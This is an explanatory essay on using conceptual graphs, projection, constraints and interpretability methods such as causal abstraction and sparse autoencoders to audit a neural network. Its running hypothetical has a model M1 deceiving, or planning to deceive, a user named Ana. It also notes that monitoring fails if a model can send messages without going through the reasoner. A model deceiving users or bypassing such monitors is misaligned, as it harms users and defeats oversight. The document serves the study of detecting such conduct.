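Call the question *Q* and the graph of known facts *G*. A projection π sends every box of *Q* to a box of *G* and every circle of *Q* to a circle of *G*, on two conditions:

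- If line number *i* of a relation *r* leads to the box *c* in *Q*, then line number *i* of π(*r*) leads to π(*c*) in *G*.
- Labels may stay the same or become more specific, so label(π(*x*)) ≤ label(*x*) for every node *x*.

A box can be more specific in its type, its referent, or both. `[System]` can map to `[Model: M1]`, but `[Model: M1]` can't map to `[System]` or `[Model: M2]`. If a projection from *Q* to *G* exists, *G* contains all the information in *Q*, so *G* implies *Q*.

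Suppose the known fact is

`[Model: M1]←(Agnt)←[Deceive]→(Ptnt)→[User: Ana]`

and the auditor asks whether any system misleads a person:

`[System]←(Agnt)←[Mislead]→(Ptnt)→[Person]`

| Node in the question | Node in the fact | Why the match is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| `[Mislead]` | `[Deceive]` | Deceive ≤ Mislead |
| `[System]` | `[Model: M1]` | Model ≤ System, and the question names no system |
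| `[Person]` | `[User: Ana]` | User ≤ Person, and the question names no person |
| `(Agnt)` | `(Agnt)` | line 1 leads to the event and line 2 to the agent |
| `(Ptnt)` | `(Ptnt)` | line 1 leads to the event and line 2 to the patient |

The answer is yes, as the table shows. For users who want more explanation, Chein and colleagues break a match into small steps, each of which specialises one label, merges two boxes or deletes a duplicate.

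The query "a person misleads a system" has no projection into the recorded graph. `(Agnt)` can only map to `(Agnt)`, so `[Person]` would have to map to `[Model: M1]`, and Model isn't a special case of Person. The missing projection shows only that the recorded fact doesn't imply that Ana misled M1, not that she never did.

Two boxes in a question can map to the same box in a fact. If a question uses two `[User]` boxes to check whether M1 deceived two users, the single fact about Ana would be enough for a yes. Baget and Mugnier deal with this by adding a relation between the boxes that means "is different from".

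### Why a match is a proof

Write Φ for the translation into formulas, *V* for the vocabulary and ⊨ for "implies". The main theorem is that

*Q* projects into the normal form of *G* if and only if Φ(*V*), Φ(*G*) ⊨ Φ(*Q*).

Baget (2004), in *Improving the Forward Chaining Algorithm for Conceptual Graphs Rules*, credits soundness (a match guarantees that the conclusion follows) to Sowa's 1984 book. He credits completeness (if the conclusion follows, there is a match) to a 1996 paper by Mugnier and Chein.

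*Simple Conceptual Graphs Revisited* (Baget, 2003) gives short proofs of soundness and completeness. For soundness, suppose there is a projection from *Q* to *G*, and *G* is true in some world. Then some assignment of *G*'s boxes to things in that world makes *G* true, and applying the projection followed by this assignment makes *Q* true as well. For completeness, suppose *G* implies *Q*, and consider a world whose things are *G*'s boxes and where nothing holds beyond what *G* and the vocabulary state. *G* is true in that world, so *Q* is too. The assignment of *Q*'s boxes to *G*'s boxes that makes *Q* true is a projection from *Q* to *G*.

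The second argument fails if two boxes in *G* have the same name, because both boxes then refer to the same thing. Suppose one record contains `[Deceive]→(Agnt)→[Model: M1]` and another contains `[Advise]→(Agnt)→[Model: M1]`. The answer to "Is there a system that both advises and deceives?" is yes, but the question's graph has a single `[System]` box, which can't be mapped to both `[Model: M1]` boxes at once. Two groups of researchers independently found counterexamples of this kind.

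The usual repair is to merge all boxes that share a name, which puts the graph in normal form. A simple program can do this in time proportional to the size of the graph. Another repair changes the question instead, but according to Baget this discards structure that would speed up the search. Neither repair merges boxes without names. If an analyst decodes "a user" from two places in a network, the two boxes stay separate until someone has grounds for saying they are the same user.

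### How hard the search is

Finding a projection is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed match quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. With ten boxes in the question and a thousand in the facts, there are 10³⁰ ways to assign the boxes. Practical programs place one box at a time and back up as soon as a link fails. The problem is equivalent to constraint satisfaction, in which you choose values for variables subject to restrictions, so these programs can use search methods developed for it.

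Questions shaped like trees are much easier. "Does any system mislead a person?" is one, because it has two branches that never meet. A program can start at the tips of the branches and work inwards, listing the boxes in the facts that could match each box in the question. The running time is then polynomial, so it grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the graphs. "Does any system mislead a person it advises?" has a loop, because the same two participants take part in both events. One loop in a small question is harmless, but the search can take impractically long for large questions with many loops.

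### Why a simple graph can't contradict itself

The graphs described so far, which the literature calls simple conceptual graphs, contain only "and" and "there is". Every simple graph and every statement in the type hierarchy is true in a world where everything belongs to every type and every relation holds among all things. A contradiction is true in no world, so no simple graph can be a contradiction.

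You could attach "honest" to M1 in the same graph that makes it the agent of a deception, and a computer would find no contradiction. You could also label M1 both "safe" and "unsafe", since these are only two different labels until someone states that they exclude each other. If a tool extracts only simple graphs from a network, they will pass every consistency check, whatever the network represents. The check can find a contradiction only if the auditor adds constraints or negation.

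### Catching a bad fact with a constraint

Constraints come in two kinds. A negative constraint has the form "if this holds, that must not", and a positive constraint has the form "if this holds, that must too". Suppose a system must not mislead anyone it advises. The condition is

`[System: *s]←(Agnt)←[Advise]→(Ptnt)→[Person: *p]`

and the forbidden part is

`[?s]←(Agnt)←[Mislead]→(Ptnt)→[?p]`

The recorded facts are

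`[Model: M1]←(Agnt)←[Advise]→(Ptnt)→[User: Ana]`

`[Model: M1]←(Agnt)←[Deceive]→(Ptnt)→[User: Ana]`

The computer merges the boxes named M1 into one box and those named Ana into another. It then finds a projection of the condition that maps *s* to M1 and *p* to Ana, and tries to extend it to the forbidden part. `[Mislead]` can map to `[Deceive]`, whose agent is M1 and whose patient is Ana, so the extension succeeds and the facts violate the constraint. If Ana had deceived M1 instead, the condition would still match, but the extension would fail because there would be no deception with M1 as its agent.

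The match identifies both facts and the constraint they violate, so the auditor knows where to look. The auditor still has to work out which facts to believe, since M1 may really be deceiving Ana, or whoever decoded the second fact may have made a mistake. Chein and colleagues use constraints, along with limits on the types each relation can take, to keep people from entering absurd descriptions of photographs.

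In ordinary logic, adding a negative constraint means denying the whole pattern, as you would by drawing a cut around it. A positive constraint instead tests whether the record is complete enough. For example, if every piece of advice must have a source document, the facts above violate the constraint because they include no document, even though one may exist.

### Rules, and the same drawing used two ways

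A rule has the same two-part form as a constraint, but the computer uses it to add information. If the first part matches the facts, the computer adds the second part to them. For example, a rule might add "unsafe" to any model that deceives something. Applying it to the facts about M1 gives "M1 is unsafe" in one step, whereas the beta proof of a similar conclusion took several.

Confusing a rule with a constraint can hide what an auditor wants to find. Baget and Mugnier draw a single graph that pairs "researcher" with "member of a project". Used as a rule, it lets you conclude that K, a researcher, belongs to some project, whereas used as a constraint, it makes a record without K's project inconsistent. Similarly, "every piece of advice has a source document" exposes missing sources when used as a constraint, but as a rule it hides them by making the computer add an unnamed document for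 each piece of advice.

Baget and Mugnier also allow no conclusions from a record that violates a constraint until someone repairs the record. This is safer than Peirce's rules, which let you prove anything from a contradiction. But it also means that learning a new fact can cancel earlier conclusions, which never happens in ordinary logic.

A computer can also go on applying rules forever. If the rule is that every whole number has a successor, applying it to 0 creates a new number, which needs its own successor, and so on. This can happen when rules introduce new unnamed things. Baget and Mugnier call a rule "range restricted" if its second part introduces none, and a computer always finishes applying a set of such rules. The rule about unsafe models is range restricted, but the rule about source documents isn't.

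| What the record contains | Question | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| facts only | does the query follow? | NP-complete |
| facts and negative constraints | is it consistent? | co-NP-complete |
| facts and positive constraints | is it consistent? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| facts and any rules | does the query follow? | semi-decidable |
| facts and range-restricted rules | does the query follow? | NP-complete |
| facts, any rules and constraints | is it consistent? | undecidable |
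| facts, range-restricted rules and constraints | is it consistent? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| facts, range-restricted rules and negative constraints | is it consistent? | co-NP-complete |

"Co-NP-complete" means that a violation is easy to confirm once found, but ruling out every violation may take a very long search. "Π₂ᵖ-complete" is believed to be harder still, because the computer has to search for an extension for each match of the condition. "Semi-decidable" means that a procedure can eventually confirm any yes answer but may run forever when the answer is no. With unrestricted rules and positive constraints, it may never be possible to confirm even an inconsistency, since a later rule might add what the constraint requires.

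An auditor who needs an answer every time should use only range-restricted rules and negative constraints where possible. Even then, the answer may take a long time. Baget (2004) recalls that a program using rules and constraints took six days to list all solutions to an office-allocation exercise that he calls a toy example.

### Adding "not"

A milder form of negation applies only to single relations. In *Simple Conceptual Graphs with Atomic Negation and Difference*, Leclère and Mugnier mark each relation node with a plus or a minus. A graph is contradictory when its normal form contains both +*r* and −*s* between the same things in the same order, with *r* ≤ *s*, meaning that *r* is either the same relation as *s* or a special case of it. For example, if "deceives" is a special case of "misleads", a graph that contains both `+deceives(M1, Ana)` and `−misleads(M1, Ana)` is contradictory.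 A graph can consistently contain `+misleads(M1, Ana)` and `−deceives(M1, Ana)`, because M1 might mislead Ana by accident.

Once graphs can negate even single facts, a query can follow from the facts without having a projection into them. Leclère and Mugnier describe a pile of three cubes with A on B and B on C. A is blue, C is not blue, and B's colour is not recorded. There must be a blue cube directly on top of one that isn't blue, because if B is blue then B on C is an example, and if it isn't then A on B is. But there is no projection, since the facts don't settle which pair it is.

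To find conclusions like this, a computer must consider the different ways of filling in what the record leaves open, which makes the problem Π₂ᵖ-complete instead of NP-complete. If you accept only answers that come with a specific example, projection is sound and complete again, and the logic is intuitionistic, like that of the flower calculus.

Databases often treat any statement they don't contain as false. An auditor who does the same relies entirely on the decoder having found everything relevant. If the decoder missed the deception, the result will be that M1 does not deceive Ana, with no sign of the error.

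If conceptual graphs allow negation around whole graphs, they become as expressive as Peirce's beta graphs, and no procedure can always decide whether one graph follows from another.

### Plans and beliefs

Now suppose that M1 hasn't deceived anyone but plans to:

```
[Model: M1]←(Agnt)←[Plan]→(Thme)→[Situation:
    [Model: M1]←(Agnt)←[Deceive]→(Ptnt)→[User] ]
```

"Thme" is short for theme, which here means what the plan is about. The outer graph asserts that there is a plan, and the inner graph describes the planned situation without asserting that it happens. Chein and colleagues give the example of a picture of a boy holding a teddy bear, where the description may be true in the picture but false outside it.

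A computer searches nested graphs by matching outer boxes with outer boxes and inner boxes with inner ones. The question "does any system mislead a person?" therefore doesn't match this graph, and neither does the constraint on advice. To find the plan before M1 carries it out, the auditor needs another constraint, with a `[Plan]` outside and a `[Mislead]` inside.

The position of the `[User]` box also affects the meaning. If the box is inside the situation, the graph means that M1 plans to deceive some user or other, who may not exist yet. If the box is outside and linked to the deception, the graph means that there is a particular user whom M1 plans to deceive. Sowa makes the same distinction with "Tom believes that Mary wants to marry a sailor", which may or may not be about an actual sailor.

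A simple graph can't express any of this. Its translation is a list of statements joined by "and", all of them asserted. If you flattened the nested graph into such a list, one item would be that there is a deception with M1 as its agent, and M1 would stand accused of something it had only planned. Common Logic doesn't solve the problem either. It can treat a proposition as a thing, and it can quote a sentence, but it can't connect the proposition with what the sentence states. Sowa's chapter turns to an extension called IKL, whose operator "that" makes the connection. Slightly simplified, the plan becomes

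∃p (Plan(p) ∧ Agnt(p, M1) ∧ Thme(p, that ∃d ∃u (Deceive(d) ∧ User(u) ∧ Agnt(d, M1) ∧ Ptnt(d, u))))

This separates planning an act from carrying it out, but it doesn't determine what else follows from having the plan. Matching lets you generalise inside a box, which seems reasonable here, since a plan to deceive a user is also a plan to mislead a person. If `[Refuse]` replaces `[Plan]`, the same step fails, because a model that refuses to deceive Ana needn't refuse to mislead everyone.

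Beliefs also need to be checked separately. If M1 believes that Ana is a doctor and she isn't, M1 is mistaken but the graph is consistent. If M1 believes both that she is a doctor and that she isn't, its beliefs contradict each other, but a computer will detect this only if someone programs it to run the consistency check inside the box that contains those beliefs.

Sowa classes enclosures for anything other than negation as research extensions, and reported in 2008 that there was no consensus on definitions for a standard. Until auditors agree on the rules for "plans" and "believes", two auditors could load the same nested graph into different programs and get different conclusions.

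## Three views of whether a network can be read as a graph

Peirce's and Sowa's rules work on any graph that someone draws, but an auditor can use them to learn about a neural network only if the graph describes that network. People disagree about whether any graph could. On the *structural* view, a network that handles relations well contains relational structure that someone could read. On the *eliminativist* view, nothing inside the network corresponds to a graph's separate nodes and links, so any graph misdescribes it. On the *external* view, the graph should stay outside the network, either as a hypothesis to test or as a separate system that reasons with the network's output.

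Most of the philosophical arguments date from around 1988, when networks were small and the dispute was about the human mind. Connectionists proposed that the mind is a neural network, and their critics thought it had to work with symbols. Some of these arguments support a different conclusion when you apply them to a language model.

### Why relations seem to need structure

Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 attack on connectionism, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, starts from the fact that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They call this systematicity. A tourist with a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but no native speaker is like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect the same of animals, so that if you can teach an animal to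 choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, you can probably teach it to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

Their explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, as the two sentences do. For this to work, a complex representation must literally contain simpler ones, and the processes that operate on it must respond to how those simpler ones are arranged.

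To see the difference, imagine two machines that infer *A* from "*A* and *B*". One writes expressions on a tape, and whenever it finds one of the form "*P* and *Q*", it writes *P*. The other is a network in which a node labelled "*A* and *B*" excites a node labelled "*A*". Changing the symbols on the tape changes what the first machine does, but swapping the network's labels doesn't affect its behavior, because the labels are only notes for the reader.

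The same point applies to reading a drawing of a network as a relation graph. An arrow from X to Y in a wiring diagram means that X sends activation to Y, so it can't also mean that X loves Y.

Fodor and Pylyshyn show that a network can't do without structure just by having one feature for each pairing of a filler with a role, such as "John as the lover" or, in the running example, "the model as deceiver". "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" would activate the same six features: John as agent, loving, Mary as patient, Bill as agent, hating and Sally as patient.

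More specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would separate the two sentences, but then the network would need about as many features as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. Even these features couldn't distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary". A conceptual graph can distinguish them because each event gets its own box with its own agent and patient.

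Fodor and Pylyshyn meant this as an argument against networks. But today's language models easily handle both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", so the same reasoning now suggests that they contain structured representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn always accepted that a network could implement a symbol system, just as it can implement any computer. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, describes the resulting dilemma for connectionists: if they can't explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate, and if they explain it by implementing symbols, they have no alternative to symbols. An auditor would be happy with the second outcome, because graphs can describe symbol systems.

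McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, defend a modern version of this view. They argue that ordinary networks come to encode symbolic structure without anyone designing them to, and test this with tensor product representations, Paul Smolensky's 1990 formula for binding fillers to roles.

Behaviour is weaker evidence of structure in a language model than in a person. Fodor and Pylyshyn could ask how nature manages to produce only systematic minds if thoughts have no parts. The obvious rival explanation for a language model is that it has seen enormous numbers of sentences in both orders. It might be systematic only where its training text was dense. Success with unfamiliar combinations of fillers and roles is therefore much better evidence for structure than success with John and the girl.

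### Almost symbols

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, took a position between symbols and no symbols. He held that networks have distributed representations of concepts. Exact laws govern the individual units, the network's simple computing elements, but an analyst can usually work out only approximately how patterns of activity over many units interact. A formal description in terms of concepts will therefore be incomplete or imprecise. He compared the relation between the levels of units and concepts to that between quantum and classical mechanics. Even McCarthy (1987), who had championed the use of logic in AI, thought a level between symbols and neurons "plausible enough to be worth exploring" in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*.

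If Smolensky is right, an auditor's formal graph will either be incomplete, and so lack coverage, or be imprecise, and so not quite faithful. Imprecision also builds up over a proof. If each of ten steps holds in 95% of cases and the failures are independent, all ten hold in only about 60% of cases. Peirce's rules provide no way to record this, because every graph on the sheet counts as simply true.

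Meaning may be approximate too. Smolensky expected a network's representation of coffee to vary with context. The representation found by comparing a can with and without coffee would differ from the one found by comparing a man with and without coffee. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that the inference from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" to "turtles are slower than Ferraris" is valid only if "slower than" means the same thing in both premises. It isn't enough for the two relations to be similar, or for both to be transitive. "Furrier than" is also transitive, but nothing follows about turtles and Ferraris from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris".

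This is a serious problem for existential graphs in particular, because deiteration works only on exact copies. If an analyst labels two slightly different patterns "deceives", a proof that treats them as copies may be formally valid but reach a false conclusion about the network.

### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers proposes a practical goal he calls thought logging. A thought logger would take the facts about a network's computation, and perhaps its surroundings, and produce a running list of the network's propositional attitudes. In his short example, a chess player's log lists the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move.

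Chalmers takes the idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and having to work out from them what Karl believes, wants and means. Nobody has that much information about a human brain, but researchers can have nearly all the computational facts about an AI system, so they could attempt Lewis's thought experiment in practice. Chalmers still expects the work to take decades.

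*Reason logging* could also link each attitude in the log to the earlier ones that helped produce it, and *mechanism logging* could record the parts of the network responsible. The reason links would make the log a kind of graph, though each link would mean "helped cause". In Sowa's notation, a nested box could hold the content of each goal or judgement. You could write "0.8" next to a box, but projection would treat it as just another label, and neither Peirce's rules nor Sowa's determine what confidence to give a conclusion drawn from uncertain premises.

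Chalmers doesn't think thought logging requires the network to have a language of thought, meaning an internal system of sentence-like symbols. A thermostat set to 70 degrees has a goal in his broad sense, even though it has no such symbols. So his proposal is compatible with the structural view but doesn't depend on it. A log could be accurate, and help predict what the system will do, even if no part of the network was arranged like an entry in the log.

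The content of an attitude may also depend on things outside the network. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, a person on another planet uses the word "water" for the different substance that fills its oceans, even if everything in their head is the same as in ours. Similarly, when a graph contains `[User: Ana]`, the analyst may have supplied the name, while the network represents only the person it is talking to now. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the environment when they are available, and otherwise using descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here".

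Current methods are a long way from a thought log. In one experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when asked to name Rome's tower, the model didn't answer with the Eiffel Tower. A graph with one link between the tower and the city would predict that the edit works in both directions.

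Sowa makes the boldest claim on the structural side. He considers Peirce's diagrams and rules a good candidate for a natural logic that reflects the neural processes behind thought and language. If he is right, existential graphs would resemble those processes and not just be a convenient notation for them. But his claim is about brains, so extending it to a transformer would require finding operations in the network that function as a cut or as iteration.

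No one appears to have published an attempt to write a trained network's activations as existential graphs or conceptual graphs. The nearest work produces statements that would be easy to convert into such graphs. For example, Chalmers describes a probing method by Feng and colleagues that outputs relations such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

### The case against separate beliefs

An eliminativist about something claims that it doesn't exist. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, whose two-volume collection of 1986 helped make connectionism popular, can seem more eliminativist than they were. They doubted that the mind follows rules, but not that it represents things. They thought that behaviour could look rule-governed without any explicit rules behind it. Their best-known network, which learned to turn "go" into "went", represented each word as a large pattern over fine-grained features of sound.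 Fodor and Pylyshyn quote them as strongly committed to the study of representation.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) made the fully eliminativist argument in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They argue that everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate states, each with its own meaning and effects. Suppose the butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he concludes that the butler is lying. We assume there is a fact about whether he reasoned from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

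Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network, Network A, to judge whether sixteen statements, such as "Dogs have fur", were true. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and they trained it until its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly judged "Cats have legs" to be true and "Cats have scales" to be false, though neither statement was in its training set, so it hadn't merely memorised the list.

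Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network, Network B, on the same statements plus one more. In a semantic network, you could find the node and links for the extra statement and delete them without changing anything else. Networks A and B, however, differed across many of their connections. Every answer drew on many connections, each of which helped to store many statements. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's belief that dogs have fur played a part in a given answer, because no part of the network is that belief.

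Auditors often ask this kind of question. If M1 withholds a warning from Ana, the auditor wants to know whether it did so because it judged the warning unnecessary or because its goal was to mislead her. If the model has no separate states for the judgement and the goal, a graph that shows one of them causing the action is a made-up explanation.

In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary on Smolensky's paper, Stich applies the argument to negation. Suppose someone who believed that the hippie touched the debutante comes to believe that he didn't. In a symbolic model, this change can be made by adding "not" to a stored expression and leaving the rest of it alone. In a network, retraining adjusts weights throughout, and generally no stable part represents the touching both before and after, so there is nothing to enclose in a cut, Peirce's sign for negation.

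Stich also thinks that Smolensky's comparison with physics concedes too much. If quantum mechanics is right, classical mechanics is false, however useful it may be. He compares symbols to caloric, the fluid that eighteenth-century chemists thought was heat. Theories of caloric made good predictions for decades, but caloric does not exist. A false theory can still be about real things, as Ptolemy's was about the planets. Stich admits that whether symbols are more like caloric or like planets is a judgement call.

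Ramsey and colleagues claim only that if memory works like their networks, there are no beliefs as we ordinarily understand them. They note that critics could reply that people obviously have beliefs, so their memories can't work that way. Critics can't make this reply about a language model, because the network is the system itself and not a theory about it.

One better reply is that the demonstration concerns what a network has stored in its weights, whereas most attempts to draw a graph start from activations. Chalmers distinguishes standing beliefs, which he roughly locates in the weights, from judgements active at a particular moment, which he locates in the activations. Even if the stored beliefs could not be separated, the network could still keep its current judgements apart. The argument is therefore much stronger against a graph of everything a model believes than against a graph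 of one conversation.

Ramsey and colleagues also discuss the objection that their networks might store statements separately in some way that isn't obvious. Widespread differences between individual connections don't rule this out. In the two-number example from the start, deceit had its own direction even though both numbers changed with the amount of deceit.

### Whether propositions are the wrong unit

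Someone could accept that networks have stable internal states and still think that propositions describe them poorly. Suppose one network has stored "*p* or *q*" and retrieves it directly, while another has stored only *p* and infers "*p* or *q*" when asked. The same list of beliefs could describe both, but the second network may fail when the inference is harder, and only a description of its mechanism would explain why. This objection also applies to a graph that leaves derivable statements to its rules of inference, because the rules show what follows from *p*, which may be more or less than the network would conclude.

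Chalmers accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often predict behaviour better. But he argues that it may be too complicated for people to follow, may miss patterns that many different networks share, and wouldn't give the system's reasons for an action. He expects familiar categories such as belief and desire to need refinement for AI, and some of the refined categories might not have sentence-like contents. For example, a map-like representation of a building can be accurate or inaccurate without being a list of statements.

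This reply works better for explanation than for certification. A rough description in terms of goals can help people understand a system even when it leaves out a lot, but it is too incomplete for an auditor.

### Keeping the graph outside

You can avoid much of this dispute by treating the graph as a hypothesis. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed causal abstraction, a method for testing such hypotheses. An analyst writes a small causal model with named variables and specifies which activations should carry each one. The analyst then changes those activations and checks whether the network's output changes as the causal model predicts.

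One hypothesis might be that a network represents who deceives and who is deceived in two separate places. To test this, an analyst runs the network separately on "Ana deceives Ben" and "Cara deceives Dan", then copies the activations that supposedly encode the deceived person from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the network should answer that Ana deceived Dan. If it answers that Cara deceived Dan, the copied activations carried more than the analyst thought. If it still answers that Ana deceived Ben, the copied activations didn't carry the information or the network didn't use it. The hypothesis's score is the share of correct predictions over many pairs of sentences.

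An arrow in the causal model means that one variable affects another. The relation graph is what the variables' values represent in a particular run, such as a `[Deceive]` box with Ana as agent and Ben as patient. Treating the causal model as a relation graph would repeat the mistake of reading a wiring diagram as a statement.

The test measures faithfulness, regardless of whether the network "really" contains symbols. Smolensky's position would be compatible with this test, since an approximate description can earn a high but imperfect score. The drawback is that the score applies only to the inputs and variables someone thought to test.

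The graph can also belong to a separate program that does the reasoning. The network turns text into a graph, and the program draws conclusions from it using projection or Peirce's rules. Smolensky gives a reason for dividing the work this way, though he was writing about people. He says explicit rules suit science and law because many people can access them and check whether a conclusion follows, and even a beginner can apply them. An expert's intuition lacks these advantages but is often better at the task.

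An auditor can certify that the reasoner's conclusions follow from its graph, but not that the network read the text correctly or represents the same facts internally. If the reasoner blocks every message whose graph violates a constraint, the network's internal representations matter mainly because they affect the graph. But the auditor still needs a description of the network if it can send messages without going through the reasoner.

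### Where the views part

The three views lead to different expectations on five points.

| Question | Structural view | Eliminativist view | External view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do concepts come in units that a node can name? | Yes, and each unit keeps its meaning from one context to another. | No. Labels fit some contexts and fail in others, because each part of the network serves many concepts. | There need only be enough stable units for the task under test. |
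| Can someone decode relations? | Yes, including for new combinations of fillers and roles. | Only in patches, and the decoder may be doing the combining itself. | Yes for the relations in a successful hypothesis. A separate reasoner can take relations from the network's output instead. |
| Does the network compute with them? | Yes. Swapping two fillers changes later behaviour as the graph predicts. | No. Edits have scattered side effects or work only for some prompts. | This is what the intervention tests, and a graph that fails is discarded. |
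| Do negation and deduction carry over? | Yes. "Not" works the same way on any content, and inferences of the same form succeed or fail together. | No. The network learns them case by case, with gaps that logic doesn't explain. | They need not, because the reasoner outside can supply them. |
| Is there one right graph? | Yes, apart from differences of notation. | No graph is right. | Several may pass the same tests. |

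Smolensky would expect the structural answers to be roughly true, and to fail more often as the tests become more demanding. A single success or failure is therefore hard to interpret. If an edit works on 90% of sentences, the network might have the structure and the analyst might have located it imperfectly, or the structure might be only an approximation. Checking whether failures become rarer as methods improve would help distinguish these explanations.

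Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that if a mind draws conclusions by responding to the form of its premises, it shouldn't be able to infer *P* from "*P* and *Q* and *R*" but not from "*P* and *Q*". In their view, nothing prevents a network without structure from handling premises with one, three or five parts and failing on those with two, four or six. They exempt failures on the longer or more complex of two inferences, since a mind could run out of capacity on it. A language model that fails only on long proofs is therefore compatible with the structural view, but one that fails on short proofs after a change of names or topic counts against it.

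The external view is the hardest to refute because its holders claim the least. They can replace a graph that fails and accept several that pass. But if two graphs pass every test and only one contains "the model deceives the user", the auditor still doesn't know whether to report deception.

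## Do learned concepts come in units that a node can name?

On the structural view, each node in a graph should match something in the network that keeps its meaning from one context to another. Single coordinates don't keep their meaning in this way, so researchers look for directions. But a network can represent far more concepts than it has coordinates, and then the reading along any direction includes at least some interference from other concepts.

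### Three concepts in two dimensions

In the two-number example from the start, "deceit" and "user" had perpendicular directions, so a change in one didn't affect the reading of the other. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. To fit in a third concept, a network could space three directions evenly around a circle:

- deceives: (1, 0)
- advises: (−0.5, 0.87)
- refuses: (−0.5, −0.87)

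To read how active a concept is, you multiply the activation by the concept's direction, number by number, and add the results.

| Active concepts | Activation | "deceives" reads | "advises" reads | "refuses" reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deceives | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| advises, refuses | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, "advises" and "refuses" should read 0 but read −0.5 because of interference from "deceives". The network can remove this interference by treating negative readings as zero. That doesn't help in the second row, where the two active concepts weaken each other to half strength, or in the third, where all three cancel out.

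Storing more concepts than there are dimensions is called superposition. It works well if few concepts are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that the number of features that one layer can store and the next can easily read grows exponentially with the number of neurons, under reasonable assumptions about how few features are active at once.

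### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo superposition. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a long list *f* of feature strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

*f* = σ(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*ₔ*f* + *b*ₔ

Here σ sets weak or negative values to zero, and each column of *W*ₔ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the constants *b* to make

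‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*f*)

as small as possible. The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation, and *S* penalises having many features active at once. Some versions instead allow only a fixed number of active features. The researcher chooses how many features the list has, which is the size of the SAE's dictionary. An SAE with three features should recover the three directions above if it sees enough activations with one active concept each.

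Training rewards accuracy and sparsity, neither of which depends on meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no method of this kind can reliably separate two concepts that always occur together in the data.

Researchers name a sparse autoencoder's features after it has learned them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, gave the language model GPT-4o-mini passages that activated a feature to different degrees and asked it to describe the feature. Researchers usually score a description by testing how well it predicts where the feature will be active in new text, as Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) do in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. A label is therefore a hypothesis about what activates a feature, and provides little information about how the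 feature affects later computation.

### Features that split, combine and go missing

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. Earlier work had already given reason to doubt that they do. In a larger dictionary, a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, had split into three separate features for letters, digits and encoded text.

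"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, by moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some features could replace similar ones in the smaller SAE. Others made its reconstructions more accurate, so the smaller SAE had been missing the information they carried. The 1,536-feature dictionary had 657 features without a close counterpart in the 768-feature one, including a feature for "make sure".

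Features in larger dictionaries also combined concepts. The team trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary, and it split each direction into about four parts on average. The feature for Albert Einstein was split into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, but GPT-4o-mini, given descriptions of the parts, picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time.

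The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Three colours and three shapes need only six features, but a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, activates only one per picture.

An auditor who uses conceptual graphs can manage splitting. If "deceives" splits into "lies" and "misleads by omission", the auditor can put both under Deceive in the type hierarchy. The graph's level of detail will depend on the dictionary size the auditor chose, but no information is lost.

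Absorption is more serious. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines a feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B model that was active on words starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms, yet it was inactive on "short". A feature specific to the word "short" was active instead, and it had absorbed the information about the first letter. Switching this feature off sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" direction from it.

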